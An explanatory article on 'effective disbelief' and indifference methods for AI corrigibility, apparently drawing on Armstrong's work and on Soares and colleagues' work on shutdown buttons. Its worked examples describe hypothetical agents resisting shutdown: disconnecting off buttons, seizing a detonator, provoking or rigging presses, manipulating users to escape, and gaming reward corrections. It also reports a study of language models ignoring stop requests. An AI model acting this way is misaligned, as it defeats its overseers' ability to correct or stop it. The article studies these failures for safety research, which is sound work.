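# Effective disbelief: making an AI act as if an event will not occur

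## Why an agent resists being switched off, and what indifference methods try to change

Effective disbelief is a way of changing an artificial agent's reward so that the agent behaves as if a chosen event could never happen, while its beliefs about that event stay accurate. An agent with effective disbelief in power cuts can have an accurate estimate of how often the power fails, but it makes no plans for a failure. Stuart Armstrong (2017) defined the method in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* and grouped it with several related techniques under the name "indifference". The techniques grew out of the AI safety problem that a machine that pursues a goal competently can have a reason to stop people from switching it off.

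Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, posted the first version of the paper in December 2017 and remained its only author through the third version, in February 2018. The fourth version, from June 2018, adds Xavier O'Rourke as co-author and has a new running example. In it, a robot hands out wristbands and drinks at an event and should serve only the attendees it believes are old enough. The main theorem on effective disbelief is Theorem 13 in the fourth version and has a lower number in earlier ones.

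### Expected reward and the off button

The agents in this literature choose the option with the highest expected reward. A reward (some authors say "utility") is a number that scores how things turn out. An option's expected reward is the average of the rewards it might bring, each weighted by its probability.

Suppose a machine earns one point for every paperclip it makes in a day, and there is an even chance that its operator will press the off button at noon. If the operator presses it, the machine makes 40 paperclips that day; if not, it makes 100. If the machine keeps working, its expected score is 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 100 = 70. It could instead spend part of the morning disconnecting the button, which would leave time to make only 90 paperclips but guarantee a score of 90. Since 90 is more than 70, it disconnects the button.

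In this calculation, being off is worse for the machine's score only because it means fewer paperclips, and the same reasoning applies to almost any goal that an agent can serve better by continuing to run. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) proved a general version in *Corrigibility*. In their model the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. One possible first action is slightly worse for the agent's task than the ordinary one but makes a press less likely. Their Theorem 1 shows that the agent will prefer this action if the reward available after a press is below some threshold. For the paperclip machine the threshold is 80 points, because carrying on would then be worth 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 100 = 90, the same as disconnecting the button.

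Their Theorem 2 covers the opposite mistake, which is setting the reward after a press too high. The agent will then give up other reward to get its button pressed. If it cannot reach the button itself, it might do something harmful on purpose to alarm its programmers into pressing it.

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, reached a similar result from conditions on an agent's preferences. As Thorstad (2026) restates it in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the theorem concerns an agent that has transitive preferences, plans by working backwards from its own later choices, and cares about the results of its actions but not about whether it interfered with the button. Under these and a few further conditions, the agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects with one. Thorstad disputes what people infer from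 this, arguing that getting from the theorem to an existential catastrophe requires substantial further assumptions about what such agents would want. For example, an agent's final goals might include respect for human wishes as well as its task, in which case staying switched on need not serve those goals overall.

The behaviour of current language models does not settle the matter. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran 63,000 tests on seven models. The models failed to comply with between 0.8 and 3.6 per cent of stop requests, depending on the setting, and none complied in every scenario. Indifference methods rest on a narrower claim than the one Thorstad disputes. They address agents that maximise an expected number, and the paperclip arithmetic holds for those agents.

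### Which changes to a reward change behaviour

Some changes to a reward have no effect on what an agent does. In the paperclip example, adding 5 points to every outcome makes the two options worth 75 and 95, while doubling every outcome makes them worth 140 and 180. The machine still disconnects the button in both cases.

Replacing the reward R with sR + c, where s is any positive number and c is any constant, does not change how an agent ranks its options, because the expected reward of each option changes from E[R] to s × E[R] + c. A negative s would reverse the ranking, and s = 0 would make all options equal.

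The constant has to be the same for every outcome. Suppose the designer adds 50 points only to the outcomes in which the operator presses the button. A press now leaves the machine with 90 points, so carrying on is worth 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 100 = 95. Disconnecting the button is still worth 90, so the machine leaves it connected. The adjustment has removed the machine's motive to interfere with the button but not its motive to make paperclips.

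The right adjustment is hard to find. In this example, any total between 80 and 100 points after a press would work. Below 80, the machine would disconnect the button, and above 100, it would gain by making sure the button was pressed. Calculating those limits requires full knowledge of what the machine values and what it can achieve, which is easy to get in the paperclip example but may be impossible for a more complicated system.

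### The detonator

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) starts from a case in which nobody can do that calculation. An AI follows motivations that its makers do not fully know. They want it to cooperate with humanity, but if it won't, they want to be able to destroy it before it defects, so they have someone ready to set off a detonator.

This precaution is weaker than it looks, because an AI that intends to defect will first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. But if the AI valued an explosion exactly as much as a successful defection, taking control of the detonator would gain it nothing and add a step that could fail. If it did defect, it would most likely leave the detonator alone, and the person in the room could still stop it.

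Designers could produce this indifference directly by finding the value the AI places on defection and giving the explosion the same value. But Armstrong points out that designers who could find that value would set it to zero or minus infinity instead, and would have little need for the detonator. The problem only arises when the AI's goals are too complicated to follow and nobody can say what "defection" would mean in terms of them.

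He proposed leaving the goals as they are and choosing a single event that is easy to specify, such as the result of a quantum measurement that sets off the explosives. A mechanical correction then makes the AI indifferent to how that event turns out. The AI's own expectations determine the size of the correction. The designers must be able to access and change the utility function, but they do not have to understand what it contains. According to a later reference article, also titled *Utility indifference*, this was the first technical proposal for solving any part of the problem of corrigibility, although it did not succeed. An agent is corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it.

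Soares and colleagues consider it generally unsatisfactory to penalize an agent for deceiving its programmers or blocking access to the shutdown button, because the penalty leaves the agent's original motive in place. The agent still gains by influencing its programmers, so it has an incentive to look for ways to do so that the written definition of "deception" doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues would prefer a system that never looks for them.

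Indifference methods follow that advice by changing what the agent stands to gain, not what it is able to do. Armstrong notes that the changes are simple enough to make even to a reward too complex for people to understand. He also expects the indifference to persist in an agent far more capable than its controllers. That is a strong hope, but it has some basis, because an indifferent agent has nothing to gain by trying to escape, unlike an agent that is locked in and wants to get out.

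### Histories, policies and events

The discussion so far has used a loose idea of an event that the agent can or cannot affect. The paper defines this idea precisely with a little notation.

A history h is the sequence of observations and actions so far (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1 and so on), ending with the latest observation. A complete history h_n runs to the end of the agent's last turn. A policy π is a rule for what the agent does after each history. For example, "disconnect the button, then make paperclips" and "make paperclips unless the button is down" are both policies. The agent also has a model of the world, μ, which gives the probability μ(h_n | h, π) that h will become h_n if the agent follows π.

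An event is anything that may or may not happen during the agent's history. Definition 1 of the paper's fourth version gives each event X an indicator, I_X(h_n), which is the probability that X happened given the complete history h_n of what the agent did and saw. If the agent sees the operator press the button, the indicator of the press is 1. If the agent never observes whether an event happened, the indicator can stay between 0 and 1. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of a fair coin, with an indicator of 1/2.

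Before the end, the agent can only estimate. Theorem 2 establishes that, once the policy is given, the expected value of the indicator is well defined after any history:

I_X^π(h) = Σ μ(h_n | h, π) × I_X(h_n)

The sum runs over all complete histories. I_X^π(h) is the probability of X given history h, if the agent follows policy π from then on. At the start of the paperclip machine's day, the probability of a press is 1/2 if the machine carries on and 0 if it disconnects the button.

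An event is riggable if the agent can change its probability through its actions, as the machine can with the press, and unriggable if its probability does not depend on the agent's policy. Definition 3 writes unriggability as I_X^π(h) = I_X^π'(h) for every history h and every pair of policies π and π'. The third version of the paper uses the word "unbiasable" for this property. A fair coin toss is unriggable. Before the toss, the probability of heads is 1/2 whatever the agent plans to do. Once the agent has seen the coin land, the probability is 0 or 1, and no policy can change it. In the wristband example, the robot hands out the wristbands, so it can affect whether an attendee is wearing one, but it cannot affect whether the attendee is old enough to drink.

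Armstrong explains why an off button cannot be unriggable if it is there for people to correct the agent. The person holding it is supposed to watch the agent and respond to what it does, so the probability of a press has to depend on the agent's behaviour. A button triggered by a coin toss would be unriggable, but it would not let anyone control the agent.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) later covered riggability more fully, for agents that learn their reward as they act. Its main example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and takes the answer as final. Banking gives a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask, so the process is riggable. If all four combinations of answers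 are equally likely, the chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues think that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running.

They also show that an agent can still manipulate an "unriggable" process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two rewards so that it earns the point when its own side loses. The process is unriggable because the chance of ending up with the reward for a White win is 1/2 with or without the swap. The agent will swap anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. The definition prevents the agent from changing how probable an outcome is, but not from changing which circumstances lead to it.

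All these probabilities are the agent's own estimates. According to the first version of the paper, it matters more that the agent believes an event can't be rigged than that this is true. An agent that wrongly thought it could rig a fair coin would have a reason to try.

### Three goals

Earlier work had presented indifference techniques case by case, each for its own problem, and some proposals mixed several techniques together. The paper separates them by what they are meant to achieve:

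- **Event-dependent rewards** make the agent's reward depend on which events happen, without giving it a motive to change their probabilities.
- **Effective disbelief** makes the agent behave as if a chosen event would never happen.
- **Seamless transition** moves the agent from one reward to another in such a way that it neither seeks, resists nor prepares for the change.

A designer can combine the three indifference methods, for instance by arranging a seamless transition to a reward that depends on events. Effective disbelief is the simplest of the three, since it only requires making the reward constant wherever the event happens. Theorem 13 guarantees effective disbelief only for unriggable events, so the theorem does not cover a button held by someone who is watching the agent.

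## How a constant reward makes an agent act as if an event were impossible

### A bet on a coin

An agent can bet on a fair coin toss, winning 1 on tails and losing 1,000 on heads. An ordinary agent declines, because the bet has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1,000 = −499.5 and declining has a value of 0.

An agent that is sure of tails accepts, since it expects to win 1. It has literal disbelief in heads, meaning it assigns heads a probability of zero.

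An agent can also know that the coin is fair and still accept. Suppose its designer fixes its reward at a constant c whenever the coin lands heads, whatever it has bet. Accepting is then worth 0.5c + 0.5 × 1, and declining is worth 0.5c + 0.5 × 0, so accepting is better by 0.5 for any value of c. The agent would accept even if the possible loss were a million, because a loss on heads does not affect its reward. Armstrong points out that it bets exactly as it would if it believed that heads could not happen, so it has effective disbelief in heads. Accepting still loses money half the time, and the agent can predict this accurately.

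### Theorem 13, step by step

Theorem 13 extends the coin example to any unriggable event Z. To see why it holds, suppose an agent has reached history h and is considering policy π. The total reward of a complete history h_n is R(h_n).

An agent with literal disbelief conditions on Z not happening. It multiplies the probability of each complete history by 1 − I_Z(h_n), the chance that Z did not happen in that history, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The value it gives the policy is

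W(π, h) = [Σ μ(h_n | h, π) × (1 − I_Z(h_n)) × R(h_n)] ÷ (1 − I_Z^π(h))

The divisor is the overall probability that Z does not happen.

An agent with effective disbelief leaves the probabilities alone and maximises a different reward, R' = c·I_Z + (1 − I_Z)·R. Its value for the same policy is

V(π, h) = c × I_Z^π(h) + Σ μ(h_n | h, π) × (1 − I_Z(h_n)) × R(h_n)

The sum on the right is also the top line of W, so it equals W multiplied by the divisor:

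V(π, h) = c × I_Z^π(h) + (1 − I_Z^π(h)) × W(π, h)

So far this is true of any event. If Z is unriggable, I_Z^π(h) is the same number for every policy. Call it q. Then

V(π, h) = cq + (1 − q) × W(π, h)

Unriggability makes both cq and the multiplier 1 − q the same for every policy. If q is less than 1, V is therefore a constant plus a positive multiple of W, so the two agents rank all policies in the same order. For the coin, q is 1/2 and V is c/2 + W/2.

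The value of q affects the multiplier but not the ranking, so an agent can have effective disbelief in an event it knows is almost certain to happen.

### The wristband robot

Armstrong's robot, which hands out wristbands and drinks, has this kind of effective disbelief. Half the attendees are old enough to drink, and an attendee's appearance correctly indicates whether they are old enough two times in three. The robot first gives the attendee a wristband, withholds one, or asks for ID. Asking for ID shows whether the attendee is old enough, but the robot loses 1 point for it. A human then checks the ID of one attendee in a hundred. If the robot's wristband decision was wrong, the human corrects it and deducts 1 point from the robot. Finally, the robot decides whether to serve a drink. It earns 1 point for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 point for serving someone without one.

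The designers want the robot to give wristbands only to people it thinks are old enough. Proposition 6 shows that the robot will instead give one to everybody, because giving any attendee a wristband creates a chance to earn a point.

Suppose the robot gives everybody a wristband. If there is no check, it earns 1 point per attendee. If there is a check, it earns 1 point when the attendee is old enough and loses 1 point when the attendee is too young. In the second case it also cannot gain points by serving a drink, because the human has removed the wristband. The average is 0 with a check and 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99 overall.

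Now suppose it judges honestly. Without a check, it serves the half of the attendees who look old enough and averages 1/2. The average with a check takes more working out:

- If the attendee looks old enough, the robot gives a wristband. It earns 1 point with probability 2/3 and loses 1 with probability 1/3, for an average of 1/3.
- If the attendee looks too young, the robot gives no wristband. With probability 2/3 this is correct and it earns nothing. With probability 1/3 it loses a point for the mistake, but the human adds a wristband and the robot earns the point back by serving a drink. The average is 0.

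Each case covers half the attendees, so honest judgement earns 1/6 when there is a check. Overall it earns 0.99 × 1/2 + 0.01 × 1/6 = 149/300, or about 0.497.

Always asking for ID loses 1 point per attendee and regains 1 point for each of the half who are old enough, so it averages −1/2 per attendee with or without a check.

| Policy | No check | Check | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wristbands for everybody | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
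| Honest judgement | 1/2 | 1/6 | 149/300 |
| Always ask for ID | −1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 |

Honest judgement is the best of these policies when a human checks, so the remedy is to count the robot's reward only in that case. In the notation of Theorem 13, Z is the event that nobody checks, and c is 0. Proposition 14 shows that the robot will then give wristbands and drinks only to attendees it believes are old enough.

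The robot disregards an event that has a probability of 99 per cent. It knows that nobody will check most attendees, but it behaves as if somebody will check every one. Nothing it does affects the chance of a check, so Z is unriggable. It also cannot tell when a check has not happened, because a check that finds no mistake looks the same to it as no check. So every decision it makes about a drink still has some chance of counting.

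### What each agent does when the evidence goes against it

Suppose the coin has already landed, and a witness who is right nine times in ten is about to report the result. An agent with literal disbelief in heads expects to hear "tails" with probability 0.9. An agent with effective disbelief expects "tails" with probability 0.5, like anyone else. But both accept a bet that wins 1 on a report of "tails" and loses 5 on a report of "heads". The agent with literal disbelief values the bet at 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4. The agent with effective disbelief counts only the cases in which the coin shows tails, so it values the bet at 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Both would refuse if the possible loss were 10, because the witness is not reliable enough.

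Now the witness says "heads". The agent with literal disbelief concludes that the witness made a mistake. The agent with effective disbelief thinks the coin landed heads with probability 0.9, but any bet it makes affects its reward only if the coin landed tails. If the original bet is still open, both agents take it.

Literal and effective disbelief differ when the evidence is conclusive. If an agent has given heads a probability of zero and then sees something that only heads could explain, the usual rule for updating beliefs requires dividing zero by zero. If there is any other explanation, such as a faulty camera, the agent must accept it, however far-fetched. An agent with effective disbelief knows that the coin landed heads, but every policy is now worth c. It therefore has no preference between any two actions, whether helpful or harmful, and what it does depends on how its designer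 told it to break ties. If it thinks there is even a slim chance that its camera is faulty, it will act as if the camera is faulty, as the agent with literal disbelief does.

Armstrong had encountered a similar division by zero in his 2010 work on utility indifference. His correction uses the average utility of the worlds in which an event turns out a certain way, and that average is undefined if the AI finds out beforehand that the event cannot turn out that way. He recommended using a quantum measurement as the event, because the probabilities of its outcomes would stay fixed until it happened.

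### Does it matter whether the designer changes beliefs or rewards?

Armstrong's case for changing the reward appears in *Utility vs Probability*, a post that treats disbelief as the extreme case of a more general exchange. Suppose an AI is choosing between two actions, and a designer wants it to act as if the odds of some event X were twice what they are. The advantage of one action over the other is

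P(X) × (advantage if X) + P(not X) × (advantage if not X)

Doubling the odds of X doubles the weight of the first term relative to the second. Doubling all the AI's utilities in the worlds where X happens has the same effect on its choice, if it cannot influence X. Multiplying those utilities by zero instead produces effective disbelief in X. Armstrong preferred to change the utilities because he thought giving an AI false beliefs was dangerous, and such beliefs might not be stable.

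A reader objected in the comments that changing an agent's probabilities and changing its utilities give identical results, so it makes no sense to call the first dangerous and the second safe. The reader asked for any case in which the outcomes would differ. One reply was that an agent might behave worse if it concluded "I am in an impossible world" than if it merely found itself in a world that it could not improve. Armstrong admitted that he had really preferred changing the utilities because it felt safer, since every proposal he had heard for giving an AI false beliefs seemed to fail. He then offered a better argument. Changing one probability requires adjusting all the conditional and joint probabilities that depend on it, while changing the utilities leaves the probabilities consistent. The reader answered that this adjustment is easy, because doubling the probability of every world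 in which X is true, and then rescaling, keeps everything consistent and is equivalent to observing evidence for X. Armstrong was no longer sure that there was any difference.

The reader is right about behaviour, at least for an ideal reasoner and an event it cannot influence. Theorem 13 proves that the two agents choose the same policies. According to *utility functions and probabilities are entangled*, professional traders make the same exchange when they model financial products as if losses were more likely than they are, which they often do because it makes the mathematics easier. Nobody could tell from the trades alone whether a trader feared losses or overestimated their probability. In a note at the top of *AI caught by a module that counterfactually doesn’t exist*, Armstrong explains that phrases such as "the AI believes" something false are shorthand for a change to the AI's utility.

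But an agent's beliefs have uses besides choosing its next action. An agent with effective disbelief in power cuts can tell its operators how often to expect them and improve that estimate with experience, whereas an agent that assigns them a probability of exactly zero can do neither, however many it experiences. If the designers later want the agent with effective disbelief to prepare for power cuts, they can restore its original reward, and it will already know what to expect. A capable agent with a false belief might also work out that somebody had tampered with it and try to correct the error. These practical advantages give a designer some reason to prefer effective disbelief even where the theorem predicts no difference in behaviour.

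### An oracle whose answers nobody reads

An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. It can still influence the world through its answers. If it earns a reward for accurate predictions, it may choose a prediction that comes true because people believe it, or one that persuades its users to release it. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed an oracle that answers as if nobody will read its answers.

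A random process occasionally hides the oracle's answer from everyone. This is called an erasure, E. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of 0, and people read the answer only after that. If there is an erasure, nobody reads the answer, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the prediction. The reward is therefore I_E × S(F, o), where I_E is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer and S is a scoring rule. In Theorem 13's terms, the disbelieved event is that somebody reads the answer, and the constant reward c is 0.

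The scoring rule must be one that the oracle can maximise only by giving its true expectation, such as minus the squared error, −(F − o)², where o is the oracle's answer. Because the oracle is rewarded only when its answer is erased, its best answer is the expected value of F given that nobody sees the answer. Escaping would earn it nothing, because it gets no reward in any world where people could read its message. This depends on the automatic scoring system being safe from manipulation.

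Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the prediction, the companies made profits of 25, 24 and so on down to 0. When the prediction was public, a company's profit was 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the prediction. If the network predicted 6 for a company that would otherwise have earned 6, the company earned 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The network learned only from erased episodes, in which nobody saw its prediction. Its error in those episodes fell to zero, but its error on public predictions did not, because it had learned to predict what companies would earn without a public prediction.

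The remaining error is a drawback of the design. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its public predictions would score better by predicting 10.5 for the same company, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. That prediction would be exactly right, but only because the oracle had made it.

The method also limits what people can ask. The automatic system must be able to score the answer after an erasure, so asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if somebody will test the treatment even when the answer is hidden. People must also not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer.

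*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), a later paper, describes a version in which erasures happen only in the imaginary world that the agent uses for planning, so the designers don't need to hide any real answers. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, also a later work, says such oracles can be much safer than ordinary ones, but only to the extent that they ignore the consequences of their predictions. That depends on which imaginary situation the designers choose, how the trained model represents it internally, and how several oracles interact. The post also warns that the versions people have some idea how to build are less safe than some that nobody yet knows how to build.

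### A message through a noisy wire

An agent can have effective disbelief in an event that its designers are about to cause, and still behave sensibly afterwards. Armstrong's design for this, called a false thermodynamic miracle, relies on an extremely unlikely physical accident. *Utility vs Probability* describes it as another case of multiplying some utilities by zero.

A signal travels along a wire through a gas. There is a tiny chance, ε, that the random motion of the gas molecules will replace the signal with a random one. The designers give an AI a constant utility in every world where this does not happen. A second AI, at the far end of the wire, switches on only if it receives a particular 100-bit code. The designers send that code.

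The first AI knows that the code will almost certainly arrive and that the second AI will switch on. But its choices affect its utility only if the accident happens, and in that case the signal is 100 random digits, which have a 2^−100 chance of matching the code. It therefore plans as if the second AI will stay off.

The code then arrives, as everyone expected. The agent in the coin example had no preferences left once it was certain of heads, but this AI still has some because it cannot rule out that the accident happened and the random digits matched the code by coincidence. Its actions now matter only in that case, so it changes its plans and acts sensibly in a world where the second AI is on.

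The first AI can foresee from the start that it will almost certainly change its plans, but this gives it no reason to plan differently, because its utility is constant in almost all the worlds where it changes them. The chance of an accident that leaves the second AI off is ε × (1 − 2^−100), while the chance of an accident that reproduces the code is only ε × 2^−100. The first AI therefore makes its early plans for the case where an accident leaves the second AI off.

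Relying on such small probabilities is a weakness. Commenting on Armstrong's *Un-manipulable counterfactuals* (2015), the AI researcher Paul Christiano warned that conditioning on extremely improbable events can lead to strange beliefs, such as sceptical hypotheses about the world. If the accident is rare enough under ordinary physics, an AI that cares only about worlds containing it may do better to assume that physics is not ordinary, or that it lives in a simulation where such accidents are common. It would then plan for that world instead of a normal one with one unlikely accident in a wire. The wristband robot avoids this problem because a human check with a one-in-a-hundred chance needs no strange explanation.

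## Utility indifference, and events the agent can influence

Armstrong's earlier method, utility indifference, makes an agent expect the same value whether or not an event happens. This also gives the agent effective disbelief in the event. Attempts to apply the method to an off button revealed problems that arise when the agent can influence the event.

### Shifting utilities instead of flattening them

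Armstrong's 2010 construction starts with a random event X, such as the quantum measurement in the detonator example. He sorts the AI's possible worlds into groups that share the same history up to the moment when X either happens or doesn't. Each group E has two parts: E_1, the worlds where X happens, and E_0, the worlds where it does not. U(E_1) and U(E_0) are the average utilities of the two parts. The new utility v is the same as the old utility u in E_0, but it shifts every world in E_1 by the same amount:

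v = u − U(E_1) + U(E_0)

Suppose X is a power cut that leaves a warehouse robot with one minute of battery. If the power stays on, the robot's utility averages 50. After a power cut, its utility is 4 if it puts its load down safely and 2 if it drops it. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the average is 3. The correction adds 47 to both utilities, making them 51 and 49, which average 50.

If the probability of a power cut is p, the robot now expects p × 50 + (1 − p) × 50 = 50. The result is the same for every p, and Theorem 2.3 of the 2010 paper states that the AI's decisions before X do not depend on p. The robot therefore acts as if p were zero, which is effective disbelief, and puts no resources into preparing for a power cut.

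After X, the shifted utilities still rank the outcomes. The robot prefers a utility of 51 to one of 49, so once the power has failed it tries to put its load down safely. With a constant reward, both outcomes would be worth the same, so the robot would have no reason to be careful. A designer who needs the agent to act sensibly after the event should use a shift. If the agent only has to ignore the event, a constant is simpler because nobody has to calculate the averages.

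Armstrong doubted that people could sort possible worlds into the right groups. The AI would be better at it, but he thought delegating the job to it might be dangerous. He proved that the AI can start with coarse groups and refine them later without spoiling its earlier calculations. People with only a rough version of the AI's utility function can also check that the averages match.

### From a random event to a button

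Soares and colleagues, who included Armstrong, adapted the method to a shutdown button. The agent's actions before and after the possible press are a_1 and a_2. The agent has a normal utility U_N for its ordinary task and a shutdown utility U_S that rewards it for shutting down. They combine the two as follows:

- If nobody presses the button, U = U_N.
- If somebody presses it, U = U_S + f(a_1).

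The correction f is

f(a_1) = E[U_N | no press; a_1] − E[U_S | press; a_1]

Here E[U_N | no press; a_1] is the normal utility the agent expects if it takes action a_1 and nobody presses the button. This term compensates the agent for a press, so it has no reason to prevent one. Subtracting E[U_S | press; a_1] cancels what the agent expects to gain by shutting down, so it has no reason to cause a press either. The correction has to change as the agent's prospects change. Otherwise, an agent that began indifferent and then won a lottery would have more to lose from a press, and so a reason to prevent it.

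Once somebody has pressed the button, f is a fixed number that a_2 cannot change. The agent therefore chooses its second action to maximize U_S, and shuts down.

For the first action, the agent has to consider both cases. If somebody presses the button, its expected utility is

E[U_S | press; a_1] + f(a_1) = E[U_N | no press; a_1]

If nobody presses it, its expected utility is also E[U_N | no press; a_1]. The probability of a press therefore drops out, leaving

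E[U; a_1] = E[U_N | no press; a_1]

The agent chooses its first action to maximize normal utility given that nobody presses the button. Soares and colleagues conclude that it acts exactly like an agent that is sure nobody will press the button. But its action can affect which worlds meet that condition.

### A constant reward and a riggable press

Suppose an agent earns 10 by working if nobody presses its button, and the chance of a press is 50 per cent. It can instead disable the button, which takes time but guarantees a reward of 9. It can also provoke its programmers, which raises the chance of a press to 90 per cent and earns it 9 if they do not press. The table shows the value of each action to three agents: one with a constant reward of 0 after a press, one with a constant reward of 20 after a press, and one that conditions on there being no press.

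| Action | Constant of 0 | Constant of 20 | Conditioning on no press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep working | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| Disable the button | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Provoke a press | 0.9 | 18.9 | 9 |

The agent disables the button if the constant is 0 and provokes a press if it is 20. The agent that conditions on the button not being pressed keeps working and leaves the button alone. A constant of 9 would also have kept the agent working, but the designer would have to know these figures to choose it.

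A constant reward adds its value times the chance of a press to a policy's expected utility. That chance is 0.5 if the agent works, 0 if it disables the button and 0.9 if it provokes its programmers. Because the added amount differs between policies, Theorem 13 does not apply, and the agent no longer behaves as if a press were impossible. As Thorstad restates it, Thornley's theorem covers provocation as well as prevention, so an agent that prefers what it expects after a press will reliably cause one.

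Conditioning on no press does not remove every reason to interfere with the button. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes a car-making agent that discovers that pressing or disabling its button would also increase production. The correction does not cancel that incentive. In the table, if disabling the button earned 11, the conditioning agent would disable it. The paper proposes building the agent and the button so that reaching the button uses up substantial resources, which it describes as typically not very difficult.

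### The infinite improbability drive

Now suppose the agent can buy a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning 1,000, and build a device that presses its button if the ticket loses. Nobody else will press the button, so under this plan it stays unpressed only if the ticket wins. The conditioning agent therefore values the plan at 1,000, compared with 10 for working. It buys the ticket and builds the device, and the device almost certainly shuts it down.

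The agent estimates the odds correctly, but it chooses the plan because the correction makes being shut down as valuable to it as winning the lottery. Researchers call this failure an "infinite improbability drive", after the spaceship engine in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. The agent ties bad luck to an event it ignores, and plans as if good luck were certain. The agent with a constant reward of 0 would not make this mistake, because it values the plan at only 0.001.

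Soares and colleagues give a smaller example, in which a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent on heads and nothing on tails. Watching the toss is worth 5. Building a tiny arm that presses the button on tails is worth 10, so the agent builds the arm. If there were already an arm that pressed the button on heads, the agent would want to remove it.

These incentives are more dangerous when people control the button. An agent that cannot reach the button could commit itself to acting destructively whenever it was unlucky, so that its programmers would press it. If the programmers tended to shut the agent down after news that it considered very good, it would have a reason to change that tendency. The correction removes the agent's motive to spend resources on changing only the overall chance of a press, but gives it a new motive to control the circumstances in which presses happen.

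An agent that treats a button press as having a fixed probability fails in a similar way. The reference article *Utility indifference* describes an agent that fixes this probability at 25 per cent. The agent learns that an asteroid has a 99 per cent chance of hitting Earth, and commits to pressing its button only if the asteroid hits. It then acts as if the chance of a hit had fallen to 25 per cent.

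Armstrong's 2010 construction avoids this flaw because it only compares worlds with the same history up to X. If the lottery draw takes place before X, a world with a losing ticket has the same average utility whether or not X happens, so that world never gets the value of a winning ticket. The agent also cannot make X happen only when it loses, because X is random. The version with a button compares all worlds with a press to all worlds without one, and the agent can decide which worlds have a press.

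### Disbelieving the signal, not the press

Armstrong's repair brings back a random event. The button sends its signal through a link that a rare random fault can block, and the agent's utility changes only if somebody presses the button and no fault occurs. The agent then acts as if the signal will not get through, rather than as if nobody will press the button. Armstrong suggests taking the randomness from a chaotic process, or from a past process whose result has been recorded but not yet revealed.

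The correction now compares presses that work with presses that fail. The value of a first action becomes

P(no press; a_1) × E[U_N | no press; a_1] + P(press; a_1) × E[U_N | press and fault; a_1]

The agent uses the true probability of a press, but plans as if any press will fail. In the earlier example, suppose that after a failed press it carries on and earns 10. Working is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10, which is still better than disabling the button for 9. The improbability drive disappears because the lottery plan is worth only about 0.001, since a failed press doesn't turn a losing ticket into a winning one.

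It returns if the agent can influence the fault. The agent could press its button for certain and arrange for the link to fail only if the ticket won. Every failed press would then come with a winning ticket, so the plan would be worth 1,000 again.

Soares and colleagues suggested that some form of counterfactual reasoning might fix the problem. They noticed that their agent's behaviour resembled evidential decision theory, which judges an action by how good the news of having taken it would be. Reasoning counterfactually means asking what would happen if something changed the button's state without changing anything that led up to it. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe a method called causal indifference that calculates the agent's utility in this way. Such an agent does not try to influence its instructions but prepares for all of them. It still has no incentive to keep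 the person giving them properly informed.

*Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* gets the same effect from the roll of a three-sided die. On one rare result, an invisible mechanism stops the button from going down, and on another rare result, it pushes the button down. Otherwise the button works normally. The agent gets its normal utility only if the mechanism has held the button up, and its shutdown utility only if the mechanism has pushed it down. It can see the button but not the die. Pushing the button makes no difference in the worlds where the agent can get utility, so it has no reason to press or protect the button. If both rare results have equal weight, the agent pursues the average of its two goals until it sees whether the button is down, gathering resources and putting off important decisions.

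Armstrong's paper on indifference methods describes a general version of this design, called a causal counterfactual. The design rewards the agent only if one of two unriggable events happens, one of which looks to the agent exactly like an ordinary press and the other exactly like no press. Theorem 11 shows that, under this design, an agent certain of a press will maximise the reward chosen for that case.

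### The ruinous bet

Even if the fault is truly random, an agent that disbelieves the signal will make terrible bets. Suppose a fault blocks one signal in a million. The agent offers a businessperson a bet on what will happen when it presses its own button. If the signal gets through, the agent will hand over everything it owns. If a fault blocks the signal, the businessperson will pay the agent ten times as much. The businessperson accepts because they are almost certain to win. The agent considers only the case where the signal fails, so it values the bet as a sure win. It presses the button, the signal gets through, and it loses everything.

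The agent in the die example has the same weakness. It acts as if the button's state had nothing to do with whether anybody meant to press it, so it will take any bet that would make sense if that were true. Soares and colleagues also noted that Armstrong's version leads an agent to take bad gambles.

Using an event the agent cannot rig does not prevent this, because effective disbelief itself makes the agent ignore the losing side of the bet. The agent that disbelieved in heads bet on tails at any odds for the same reason. If faults were more frequent, the agent would win more often, but it would still ignore its losses. The designers could forbid it to gamble, but they would also have to recognise less obvious bets, such as a contract that pays well only if the agent is still running next week.

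### When the button fails

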